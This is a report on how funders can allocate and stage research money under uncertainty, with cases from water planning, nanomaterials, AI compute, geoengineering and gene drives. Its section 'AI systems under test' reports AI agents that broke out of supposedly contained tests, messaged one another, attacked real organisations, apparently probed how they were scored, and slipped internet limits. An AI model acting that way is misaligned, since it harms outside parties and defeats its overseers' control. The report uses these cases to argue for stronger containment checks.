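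### Running many futures and amending the plan

Three futures are few enough to draw up by hand. *Robust decision making*, which researchers at RAND developed, uses a computer to try a plan in hundreds or thousands of them. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe this as running the usual analysis backward. Instead of predicting the future and then finding the best plan for it, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. They work in a cycle:

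1. The people making the decision agree on their goals, the available choices and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a model of the plan under many combinations of assumptions.
3. A statistical search finds the few conditions that best separate the runs in which the plan fails from those in which it works.
4. The decision-makers amend the plan to deal with those conditions, weigh the cost of the amendment, and test the new plan in the same way.

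The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, had a 25-year plan from 2005 that relied on using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water. The plan did not allow for climate change. RAND tested it in 200 possible futures, and it failed in 120, with failure defined as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate.

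Only three of the six uncertain quantities contributed to the failures, and only in combination: rainfall at least 10 per cent lower, at least a 3 per cent drop in the rain soaking into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate on imported water than the agency expected. People who disagreed about climate change could still agree that this combination would be bad. If the agency kept the same early investments but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted if it was, the number of failures dropped to about 30. The agency chose to do that and also to expand recycling and the storage of water from wet years, which brought the number down to 25. A more ambitious plan would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out.

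The foundation could treat its even split in the same way. Suppose it cannot accept a loss above 50. The split exceeds this limit only in the future where only containment helps, with a loss of 55. Moving some money from testing to containment might change the three losses from 20, 40 and 55 to 25, 38 and 50. The amended plan meets the limit in all three futures, and its largest regret is 18 instead of 20. With a real technology, the analysts would vary quantities such as d, the chance that makers fix a fault once they know about it, and the share of the harm that containment prevents.

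Robust decision making can also reveal that a result depends on an assumption nobody has argued for. Before the US Congress renewed a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had both concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 quantities over thousands of runs and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the amount Congress would pay the uninsured. At almost any other level of payment, the guarantee would have appeared to save taxpayers money.

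Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to that debate, but they were describing the influence of their own work. The method also needs a model that connects choices to outcomes. Hydrologists have good models of how rain reaches an aquifer, but a model of how research funding changes the failures of an unbuilt machine would consist mostly of guesses. Running it ten thousand times would not improve the guesses, though it could show which ones matter. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that insisting on predictions first can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

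### How wrong the best guess can be

In *info-gap analysis*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim set out in *Information Gap Decision Theory* (2001), analysts start from a best guess and work out how wrong it could be before a plan stops being good enough. A plan that tolerates a larger error is more robust. Analysts need the guess, a measure of distance from it, and a limit that the result has to meet.

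Take the adviser who is 80 per cent sure that failures will show early, and suppose that the foundation wants an expected loss of no more than 40. If the other two futures always have equal probabilities, the plans compare as follows:

- All testing stays within the limit until the probability falls to 60 per cent, so it tolerates an error of 20 percentage points.
- All prevention tolerates an error of about 24 points.
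- The split tolerates an error of about 53 points.
- All containment has an expected loss of 41 even if the guess is right, so it misses the limit from the start. It would meet the limit only if failures were certain to show early.

On the best guess, all testing has an expected loss of 25, slightly better than the split's 25.5. But by choosing the split, the adviser accepts only half a point more expected loss for a plan that tolerates a much larger error in that guess. Analysts can also look at favourable errors, which Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* calls the opportuneness question. All testing would reach an expected loss of 20 if the true probability of failures showing early were 87 per cent, while the split would reach it only if that were certain. A funder who cares more about the chance of a very good outcome than about avoiding failure might reasonably prefer all testing.

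The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich is a persistent critic of the method. His *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* objects that the analysis is local, because it explores outward from one guess, and that it is Wald's worst-case rule under another name. Ben-Haim disputes the comparison with Wald. For a funder, the complaint about locality is more serious. When advisers' probabilities run from 20 to 80 per cent, starting at 80 favours the advisers with high estimates. Starting at 30 per cent, the split tolerates an error of less than 3 points, and an all-testing budget fails outright. Info-gap analysis therefore works best when people broadly trust the best guess and want to know how much depends on it. If they don't trust it, the funder should at least repeat the analysis from each adviser's estimate.

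### What the analyst decides in advance

None of these methods removes the need for judgement. Minimax regret is particularly awkward because adding a plan nobody would choose can change which of the others wins. Suppose somebody proposes spending the whole budget on an isolated site for the technology. This plan would lose 95 if failures show early, 90 if they are preventable, and only 20 if nothing but containment helps. Its largest regret is 85, so nobody would choose it. But it lowers the best available loss in the containment-only future from 40 to 20, which raises the split's regret there from 15 to 35. All containment still has a largest regret of 30, so it becomes the winner. An adviser who favoured containment could propose the isolated site deliberately to get this result.

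One reply is that the funder should list only plans it could carry out. Nobody should regret not building an isolated site that was never feasible. If the site is feasible, the split leaves a much larger avoidable loss than anyone had noticed, and it may be worth checking whether spending a little on isolation would improve the split. The funder can also easily repeat the calculation with each plan left out in turn to see whether the answer holds. Expected loss and Wald's rule do not have this problem, since each plan's score depends only on its own losses.

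The choice of futures matters just as much. Suppose an analyst adds a future in which the worst fault is so rare that only a very large test programme would find it. In that future, all testing loses 15, all prevention 80 and all containment 60. The split loses 65, because the third of its money that goes to testing buys a programme too small to find anything. The split's largest regret rises to 50, and all containment now has the smallest, at 45.

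Running thousands of futures makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient one by accident, but analysts still choose the model and the range of each assumption. Asking the plan's opponents which futures worry them is a sensible precaution. Even then, every run will omit any mechanism of harm that nobody has thought of. A funder should therefore be suspicious of any analysis that leaves no money for containment or open-ended searching because none of the listed futures requires it.

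Robust plans can also depend on hidden judgements about probability. If the foundation dropped the containment-only future as too far-fetched, the all-prevention plan would tie with the split, each with a largest regret of 20. Whoever kept that future on the list made a rough judgement that it was likely enough to matter. Counting failures in 200 runs involves a similar judgement, since it gives every run the same weight.

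The best defence is to publish the probability at which the decision would change. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what someone would have to believe to prefer the alternative. For the foundation, the threshold is 79 per cent. Advisers who could never agree on an exact probability may easily agree that they are less than 79 per cent sure.

### Ranking research on nanomaterials

Funders of nanomaterials research have had to divide money with little evidence about what is dangerous. Nanomaterials consist of particles or fibres up to about 100 nanometres across, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair, and may be toxic even if the same substance is harmless in bulk. Linkov, Bates and colleagues point out in *For nanotechnology decisions, use decision analysis* that formal risk analysis needs more data than exists for many nanomaterials.

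*EHS research strategy for nanomaterials* (Linkov, Bates and colleagues, 2011) proposes ranking research by how much it would help the manufacturers, regulators and consumers who have to act on it. Its model combines value-of-information analysis with *multi-criteria decision analysis*, in which people score each option against several goals, such as safety and cost, and say how much each goal matters. A study is valuable if its result could change which option scores highest. *How decision analysis can further nanoinformatics* (Bates, Larkin and colleagues, 2015) applies the same reasoning to databases, and suggests starting from specific decisions to work out which data to collect.

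Bates, Keisler and colleagues, in *Balancing research and funding using value of information and portfolio tools*, tried this on multi-walled carbon nanotubes and on nanoparticles of silver and titanium dioxide. They started with the CB Nanotool, an existing method that turns a material's properties into a hazard score, and estimated a range for each property from the scientific literature. They then repeatedly drew values from those ranges to estimate how often the material would be put in the wrong hazard class and how much a given experiment would help. Experts supplied the relative cost of each experiment.

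The researchers looked for the best combinations of experiments at each cost, because the best individual experiments may not make the best combination. Suppose that measuring a particle's shape raises the chance of classifying it correctly from 50 to 68 per cent, measuring its solubility raises it to 65, and measuring its reactivity raises it to only 60. If shape and solubility mostly settle the same doubtful cases, measuring both might raise the chance to only 70 per cent, while measuring shape and reactivity might raise it to 78. In the actual study, shape, diameter, solubility and surface reactivity appeared most often in the efficient combinations.

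This result is useful to a laboratory manager choosing next year's measurements, but the experiments improve a score whose reliability depends on the theory behind it. If nanotubes did harm through a property that the CB Nanotool leaves out, measuring that property would have no value in the calculation. The method therefore works well for dividing money among known gaps in knowledge but is of little use for finding new ones.

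### Dividing computing power among uses

Gan (2026) applies minimax regret to AI in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the model, a regulator decides how one company divides its computing power. At the start, 50 per cent goes to capability research (making AI systems more powerful), 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to serving customers. With those shares, the company takes 18 months to go from automating programming to building AI that outperforms the best human experts, while its total computing power doubles every six months.

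The model works as follows:

- The pace of capability research rises with the square root of the computing power it receives. Halving its share slows the work to 71 per cent of its former pace, but delays the end by only about four months because the total keeps growing.
- Safety knowledge grows at a rate proportional to ½ + ½√(s ÷ 5%), where s is the share for safety. Half of the learning happens anyway, for instance from studying systems in use. Doubling s from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by about a fifth.
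- The danger at any moment is (risk from time spent at the present level + risk from advancing) × e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. If H is the total danger over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Halving H would lower a 75 per cent chance to 50 per cent.
- Customers lose more from each further cut in their share. The regulator may cost them at most 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and may delay no advance by more than a year.

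Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at the starting shares, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and stresses that the results are not estimates of the real risk. If the regulator moves computing power from customers to safety research and then keeps the shares constant, the safety share can rise to 14.8 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58 per cent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51 per cent, because knowledge gained early gives protection for longer. If the starting chance is assumed to be 25 per cent instead, the early programme lowers it to 14 per cent.

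Taking computing power for safety research from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it makes customers wait longer for the finished system. Gan finds that it is better to take the computing power from customers if they could use more than about 63.5 per cent of all computing power once the work is complete. Slowing capability research is better if customers could use less than that, or if capability research takes more than 64 per cent of computing power to begin with. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That would favour slowing capability research, although the figure includes free users and internal work.

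A regulator would have to set the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan therefore lists 13 possible versions of safety research and compares 11,804 fixed divisions of computing power. The chosen division has the smallest largest regret among those that meet the limits in all 13 versions. If customers can use all the computing power freed at the end, it gives 50 per cent to capability research, 14.5 per cent to safety and 35.5 per cent to customers. The table shows six of the versions:

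| How safety research works | Chance of catastrophe at starting shares | With the fixed division | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 |
| Danger continues after the 18 months | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0 |
| It also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
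| It advances capability and improves as computing power grows | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |

In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, the division fixed in advance is never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the best fixed division for that version, even with larger budgets. The gap is small because the cost to customers does not depend on how productive safety research is, so the regulator knows beforehand which divisions are affordable. Productivity affects how much good the computing power does but has little effect on how it should be divided.

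In the other three versions, a unit of computing power spent on safety also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research. Better systems arrive sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator who had known this could have chosen more safety work. Finding out in advance whether safety work advances capability would remove the largest regret, 5.9 points, while finding out whether it is unproductive would not reduce that regret at all. This gives funders a reason to pay for research on the side effect. Gan cautions that the comparison assumes free and perfect information, so it does not show that measuring productivity is worthless.

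A division of the budget can also have low regret and still be unsafe. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the regret is zero because every affordable division turns out badly. Gan measures regret only against other fixed divisions, but in the baseline, doing more of the safety work early lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 7 percentage points, far more than the loss from not knowing which of the ten versions is true. Any such rule would also require someone to tell safety research from capability research, and Anthropic relied on best-effort labels when it estimated that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing power in one week of 2026.

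### Whether these methods have changed research budgets

There is little sign that these methods have changed how funders divide research budgets, and nobody seems to have counted the cases. The water agency changed its investments after RAND's analysis, but those were in pipes and storage, not research. The nanomaterial studies show how a funder could rank experiments, but they don't report that any funder moved money as a result. Gan's model is new and has no users yet.

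Bates and colleagues describe workshops and similar discussions as the usual way to set priorities for nanomaterial risk research. In 2012, for example, the European Commission funded a project to decide which research would allow better safety testing of nanomaterials. According to *ITS-NANO*, experts from nine organisations consulted more than 80 representatives of universities, industry, regulators, funders and campaign groups, partly through two workshops. Such meetings have an advantage over a calculation because someone present may know of a danger that the calculation leaves out.

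In September 2008 Fred Hauchman, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, suggested to the agency's scientific advisers that the agency use the value of information to rank its research more formally. According to workshop proceedings from EPA (2015), organisations usually have objective criteria for setting research priorities but often keep no formal record of how they applied those criteria, so the results can look opaque and subjective. Without such a record, it is also impossible to tell whether an analysis changed anything. A funder could fix this with almost no extra work by writing down, before the analysis, how it would divide the budget and comparing that with the division it chose afterwards.

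## Deciding when to spend and releasing money in stages

After dividing a research budget, a funder still has to choose when to spend it. A grant made ten years before a technology exists may go to the wrong problem, and one made a year before deployment may come too late to change the design. The funder can limit both risks by paying for a little research at first and releasing the rest only if early results justify it.

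### Starting early or waiting

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another danger mattered more, that a different part of AI was the risky one, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later researchers can see the real system and often have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

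Other kinds of work are less valuable if they are delayed. Correcting a field's direction early prevents more wasted work. Training is useful for more years if it comes sooner, and an hour spent recruiting people to a young field could produce a hundred hours of later work. Ord thought such efforts could plausibly be ten times as valuable early on, though he warned that very fast growth might change a field's values or make it more likely to collapse. Building skills, savings and political influence is also a safer early investment than a narrow research project, because people can redirect these resources when they learn what the problem is.

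Some research also has to happen in sequence. If a new safety test takes four years to devise, three to validate and two to write into a standard, work has to start nine years before anyone needs the test, and doubling the budget will not halve that time. Ord was least sure of this argument, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. Starting early also produces results while designs are still easy to change. Research can therefore help with one half of the Collingridge dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects at that stage.

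A rough calculation shows how to weigh these reasons. Money invested at 5 per cent a year grows by 63 per cent in ten years. If research will be ten times as well aimed by then, waiting multiplies the money's effect by about 16. An even chance that the technology will arrive first and make the research useless reduces the expected gain to a factor of about 8. If later research would be only 20 per cent better aimed, the same chance of being too late makes waiting slightly worse than spending now.

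Ord recommended a decade of building up the field, followed by more direct research. He also allowed for some early technical work, to find out whether a risk was credible and to attract other researchers. His schedule relied on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Under that schedule, direct research on AI should now be getting a growing share of the money.

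Funders who are unsure how much time they have can look for work that is useful whether it is short or long. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that urgent research also builds a community that can move to other problems if there turns out to be more time. However, some work that produces results only in the long run still has to start now. Building a strong AI safety field in China, for example, will probably take many years.

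### How fast to spend a fund

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tries to calculate how fast a funder should spend on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, a single funder divides its capital each year among safety research, influence over AI developers and savings. The chance of a good outcome rises with effort along an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts achieve little, the next ones a lot, and the last ones little again. A computer finds the spending path with the highest overall chance of success, allowing for uncertainty about when AGI will arrive.

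The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

The best schedule spends fastest when the problem is hard and time is short, and slowest when the problem is hard and time is long. The S-shaped curve probably explains this, because a funder with decades to prepare can save until it has enough to reach the steep part. Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was no more than 3 per cent a year and tentatively concluded that it should be at least 5 per cent. Compared with spending a constant 4 per cent, the best schedule improved the chance of success by 39 per cent when the difficulty was medium and AGI was expected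 around 2030, but by less than 2 per cent when the problem was hard and the expected date was 2050.

Most of the inputs were guesses, and Cook and Corlouer say that the model deals poorly with research by people outside the fund. The forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model and never recommends spending more than 5 per cent a year, even if AGI is coming soon. Its author expects that model to be wrong too. For a funder who thinks time is short, the two recommended spending rates differ by a factor of up to seven.

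Cook and Corlouer also assumed that savings would keep growing, initially at 20 per cent a year. They published on 24 October 2022 and named the FTX Foundation as one of the field's important funders. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt less than three weeks later. A funder who plans to spend most of its money later should therefore allow for the chance that the money will no longer be available.

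Keeping a reserve still makes sense. In the model, a clear warning that AGI was about a year away, with a fifth of the fund left for last-minute work, raised the chance of success by 56 per cent. The warning also made it better to spend faster beforehand. Last-minute money is presumably more useful if there are already trained people to spend it on.

Even if later research is more productive, it cannot reduce dangers that have already passed. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) imagines a regulator who promises to cap the monthly chance of an AI catastrophe and to delay development by no more than a year. In the numerical scenario, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the total is about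 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the year of delay. If safety research were only a little over half as productive as assumed, it would take all 30 months and leave no computing power for development, so the regulator could not keep both promises.

One solution in the model is to do the safety research first. The company's computing power quadruples each year, so if it starts development a year late, it can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use more of the remainder for safety research. This fits Gan's other finding that safety work done early protects for longer. Doing safety research first works less well if early lessons do not carry over to later systems, which is Ord's nearsightedness problem. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and the scenario relies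 on the AI Futures Project's judgements.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

How long to wait also depends on where new knowledge comes from. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns as time passes. Each industry can switch to a new technology that has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half the industries using the technology by then cannot switch back.

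The chance that a disaster is coming falls with every quiet year, on these numbers to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the industries where the damage would be smallest, add others slowly and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, but almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because the model assumes that damage grows with the technology's power, and because a short delay loses little when the benefits will keep growing.

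Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too fast, since they bear only part of the damage. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that a rule treating all industries alike would help but would not usually be enough. The paper's dates are only illustrative, and they depend on the assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

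Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harm shows up only through use, and that wider use makes it more likely to show up. Suppose that full use for one period is worth 1 if the technology is harmless, and causes a net loss of 3 if it is harmful. Full use in the first period is certain to reveal any harm, half use has a 50 per cent chance of revealing it, and so on. There are two periods, with no discounting. Under Gans's assumptions, the results are:

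| | 20% chance of harm | 27% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best first step if use is reversible | Full use | Full use |
| Expected gain over both periods | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Best first step if use is irreversible | Two-thirds of full use | 45% of full use |
| Expected gain over both periods | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Without any chance to learn, full use would be right at 20 per cent and no use at 27 per cent. When use is reversible, the chance to learn justifies a small expected loss in the first period. When it is irreversible, the optimist should slow down, but the pessimist should try the technology a little rather than not at all. Gans therefore generally favours faster adoption, with irreversibility as the main exception.

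The model is meant for harms such as lost jobs and misinformation, which societies have dealt with before, rather than for a catastrophe. It also allows a second period in which to react. If society could not recover from the first full-scale failure, people would not learn enough from using the technology in time to prevent it.

Gans argues that by the time harm appears, the dominant design may be so far ahead that no workable alternative exists. He recommends that funders pay for basic research on other designs before then, even if few people use them yet.

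People learn about most technologies both as time passes and through use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two. A company expands a technology that it cannot later shrink, and it may know things that the regulator does not. It also cares less about the harm than society does, or gains more from success. The regulator sets each year's limit at the level to which it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows so far. The limit rises faster after good news and more slowly after bad news.

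The company may go as slowly as it likes, because if it holds back despite being keener on the technology than society is, it probably has a reason that society would share. The limit only stops it from going faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees a better result in the worst case, and that this is the only such rule the regulator would never have a reason to change later.

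Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains why a tax is not a safe substitute for a firm limit. Years without a disaster can raise a company's confidence just enough for it to keep expanding, even though society would want to stop on the same evidence. Under a simple tax, this can continue until the losses are enormous.

A funder can use the idea by setting a maximum for each stage of a project and letting the researchers stop below it without penalty. The proofs are less helpful for choosing the maximum, because they assume that the company and the regulator start from the same probability that the technology is harmful, and people facing deep uncertainty cannot agree on one.

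### When trial and error works

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that if nobody may try anything until it is proved harmless, nobody can run the trials that would show what is harmless. Small early errors also help prevent large later ones. Bans have victims too, such as patients who die for lack of a drug, although nobody can name them.

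Wildavsky accepted that planning ahead works well for dangers that people understand. For other dangers, he preferred *resilience*, the ability to cope with a danger after it appears, because a society that spends everything on the dangers it has predicted has nothing left for those it hasn't. This is a strong argument for preparing for hidden failures by funding services that help with many kinds of danger, such as good hospitals and quick accident investigation.

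Trial and error works only if people can notice errors soon, trace them to their cause, survive the damage and stop it. The RotaShield vaccine, withdrawn in 1999, met all four conditions. CFCs did not, because their damage appeared after four decades of production. The first attempt to make mirror bacteria might cause damage that people could neither survive nor stop. A funder can check these conditions before a project starts and pay for research on whichever is weakest. For example, a register of users makes it much easier to trace harm to its cause.

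### What staging is worth

A *stage gate* is a review at which a project must meet stated conditions before the funder releases the next part of the money. Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 20 per cent chance of paying 40. If the funder commits all the money at the start, it loses 2 on average, because the expected return is a fifth of 40, or 8.

Now suppose the funder pays 2 for an experiment and the other 8 only if it succeeds. If the experiment is a perfect gate, which passes every good project and stops every bad one, the expected gain is

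0.2 × (40 − 8) − 2 = 4.4.

The project is the same, but in four cases out of five the funder now loses 2 instead of 10. Economists call the value of being able to decide later *option value*. An early gate saves more than a late one. If the funder had to spend 6 before learning anything, the gain would drop to 1.2.

Most of this value depends on the quality of the gate. If the gate still passes every good project but also lets through 90 per cent of the bad ones, the expected result is

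0.2 × 32 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 8 − 2 = −1.36.

That is a little better than paying everything at once, but the funder should still turn the project down. More generally, if the gate passes a share g of good projects and a share f of bad ones, the expected result is 6.4 × (g − f) − 2, so the project is worth starting only if g exceeds f by more than about 31 percentage points.

A funder can easily mistake a weak gate for a useful one. Passing the leaky gate raises a project's chance of success only from 20 to about 22 per cent, yet continuing is then worth about 0.7 on average, because the funder has already spent the first 2. The funder therefore sees a good reason to continue at every review, even though it should never have started the project.

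A bad project involving a dangerous technology can cause damage as well as waste the remaining 8. If each bad project that got through caused damage worth 20, the expected loss with the leaky gate would rise from 1.36 to about 15.8, while the gain with the perfect gate would stay at 4.4.

### Experiments that are hard to fail

The people who design the experiment usually want the project to continue. *Moral Hazard in Experiment Design* (Bolton, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models an investor who can see whether an experiment succeeded but cannot judge how it was set up. The investor wants a "killer experiment", which separates good projects from bad ones as sharply as possible. The project's leader enjoys the work and does not pay for the next stage, so prefers an experiment that is hard to fail. This can happen even when the leader is honest, works hard and knows no more about the project's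 prospects than the investor does.

An investor who expects this may refuse to fund the experiment at all, so good projects go unfunded along with bad ones. Drug development provides some indirect evidence. Bolton and colleagues cite research by Guedj and Scharfstein, who found that start-ups were more likely than established companies to move a drug from the first phase of human trials to the second. The start-ups' drugs then tended to have weaker results and were less likely to reach the third phase. Other explanations are possible, such as a small company having no other drug to work on.

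Giving the leader a share of the profits mostly does not help, because the share pays out only if the project is good and so gives the leader no reason to stop a bad one. Bolton and colleagues suggest paying for "proof of failure" instead, but the amount has to be right. Suppose that continuing is worth 1 to the leader if the project is bad and 4 if it is good. A payment between 1 and 4 rewards an honest test. If the payment is below 1, the leader still wants bad projects to pass. If it is above 4, the leader prefers failure even when the project is good, and would design an experiment that good projects fail too.

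A funder rarely knows these values, but it can reduce what a leader loses when a project stops, for example, by promising the team a year's salary to write up the failed project and plan another. Bolton and colleagues also discuss having an independent organisation check the experiment's design, which addresses the cause more directly. The check has to come before the experiment, since a lenient test and a strict one can produce the same report of success.

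### Solar geoengineering

Each decision to release more money can draw only on what earlier stages have tested, and for solar geoengineering the early stages leave out the main question. *A Test for Geoengineering?* (Robock et al., 2010) argues that the only way to test a reflective haze in the stratosphere is to put it there at full scale. A small trial can show whether a nozzle makes droplets of the right size. But new droplets behave differently in air that already contains a haze, where they collide and grow, and no one can confine such a haze to one place. Weather also varies so much that the climate's response would be visible only after about a decade of strong cooling, which could disrupt food production for a great many people.

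The statistics are easy to sketch. Suppose that the world's average temperature varies randomly by about 0.1°C from one year to the next, with no trend, and that researchers compare n years of a trial with n years before it. To detect a cooling of c degrees with reasonable confidence, they need roughly

n = 0.08 ÷ c².

A cooling of 0.1°C would take eight years to detect, and one of 0.01°C would take 800. Local changes in rainfall are noisier still.

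Britain's research councils used a stage gate in 2011 for the SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). The team wanted to use a balloon to hold a hose about a kilometre above an airfield and spray a small amount of water. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten describe the review in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). An independent panel asked whether the test was safe and legal, whether the team had explained its purpose clearly, whether it had thought through later uses, and whether it had a way to learn what the public thought of those uses. The panel was satisfied about safety and the law but wanted more work on the rest.

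The research councils postponed the test, and the team cancelled it in 2012. The reasons included the lack of agreed rules for such experiments and a patent application by people connected with the project, which raised concerns about conflicts of interest. The laboratory work and computer modelling carried on. The panel had to consider what the test would lead to as well as whether it was physically safe. The test would have passed a gate that covered only physical safety, since spraying water harms nobody.

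In *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), the US National Academies proposed a research programme of $100 million to $200 million over five years. Researchers would release substances outdoors only if they could not get the same information from models, laboratories or natural events such as eruptions. The Academies also wanted "exit ramps", conditions agreed in advance for ending a line of research, for instance if it proved unworkable or unacceptably risky. Without them, the laboratories, careers and supporters that build up around a programme can keep it going regardless of its results.

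ARIA, a British research funding agency, announced a climate-cooling programme of about £57 million in May 2025 that includes a few small outdoor experiments. One would send milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere on a balloon and bring it back to see how it had changed. Before any outdoor experiment, the researchers must publish an assessment of its environmental effects and consult people nearby, and the effects must be limited and reversible. These conditions are sensible for the experiments. Successful experiments would show that the dust survives, that the equipment works or that thicker sea ice lasts longer, but they would provide little evidence about how full deployment would affect rainfall in India. A funder should not treat a series of such successes as growing evidence that full deployment is safe.

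### Gene drives

The World Health Organization's guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes sets out four phases:

1. Researchers study the mosquitoes in laboratories and indoor cages.
2. They run small field trials under physical or ecological confinement.
3. They release mosquitoes over larger areas in steps, and measure the effect on disease.
4. Health authorities use the mosquitoes routinely and keep monitoring them.

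For most modified insects, each phase is larger than the last and a team can stop between them. A team may not be able to do that with a self-sustaining gene drive, because a release in the second phase could lead to the third without anyone deciding to start it. If a carrier passes the drive to 95 per cent of its offspring and leaves 10 per cent fewer offspring than other mosquitoes, the number of copies grows about 1.7-fold per generation while the drive is rare. The drive could go from one chromosome in 10,000 to one in ten in about 13 generations, perhaps a year for a tropical mosquito.

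The most important funding decision therefore comes before the first release of a self-sustaining gene drive, when the only evidence is from cages, models, remote sites and mosquitoes with less powerful modifications. Target Malaria, an international research group, has released two strains of these less powerful mosquitoes in Burkina Faso, neither carrying a gene drive. In 2019 it released sterile males, partly so that scientists, regulators and villagers could gain experience. In August 2025 it released a second strain that was meant to produce mostly male offspring.

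Later that month, the government ordered the project to stop all work in the country and said its samples would be destroyed. The national biosafety agency had approved the releases, but campaigners had opposed the project for years. The halt shows that a project can meet its funder's technical conditions and still suddenly lose permission, though it is not evidence that the mosquitoes were dangerous. Funders therefore need a plan for mosquitoes already in the field, the staff and the data.

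### AI systems under test

Staged funding also assumes that the early stages are contained. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

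In another case, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run nevertheless got round limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models.

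The damage seems to have been limited, and the companies were able to stop. But the makers had wrongly believed that these tests were contained. Rare containment mistakes also add up. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of reaching a real system, a company that runs 200 independent tests a year has an 87 per cent chance of at least one such incident.

This weakens plans that put the main safety check just before release. Bostrom (2026) argues that, under many assumptions about the risks, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He considers mainly the interests of people alive now, many of whom might die of conditions that advanced AI could cure, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Such a pause protects people only if the system stays contained while its makers test it, so for the most capable systems a funder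 or company needs a gate before testing as well as after it.

### Writing the gate

A gate should begin with one question whose answer would change whether the funder releases the money. "Has the project made good progress?" is a poor question because the answer is nearly always yes. For a test of AI agents, a better question is "Can an agent reach any computer outside the test?" If the funder would release the money whatever the answer, the team should not have to prepare for a review.

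The funder then needs to say what evidence would answer the question, and how strong it must be, before anyone collects it. A month without an escape proves little if nobody tried to cause one. One team could secretly create 20 ways to escape before an outside team searches for any it can find. If the searchers found only 12 of the 20, their failure to find any others would be weak evidence that no others exist. A funder can test a panel of reviewers similarly, by giving them old project proposals with the names removed and counting how many of the failed projects they would have approved.

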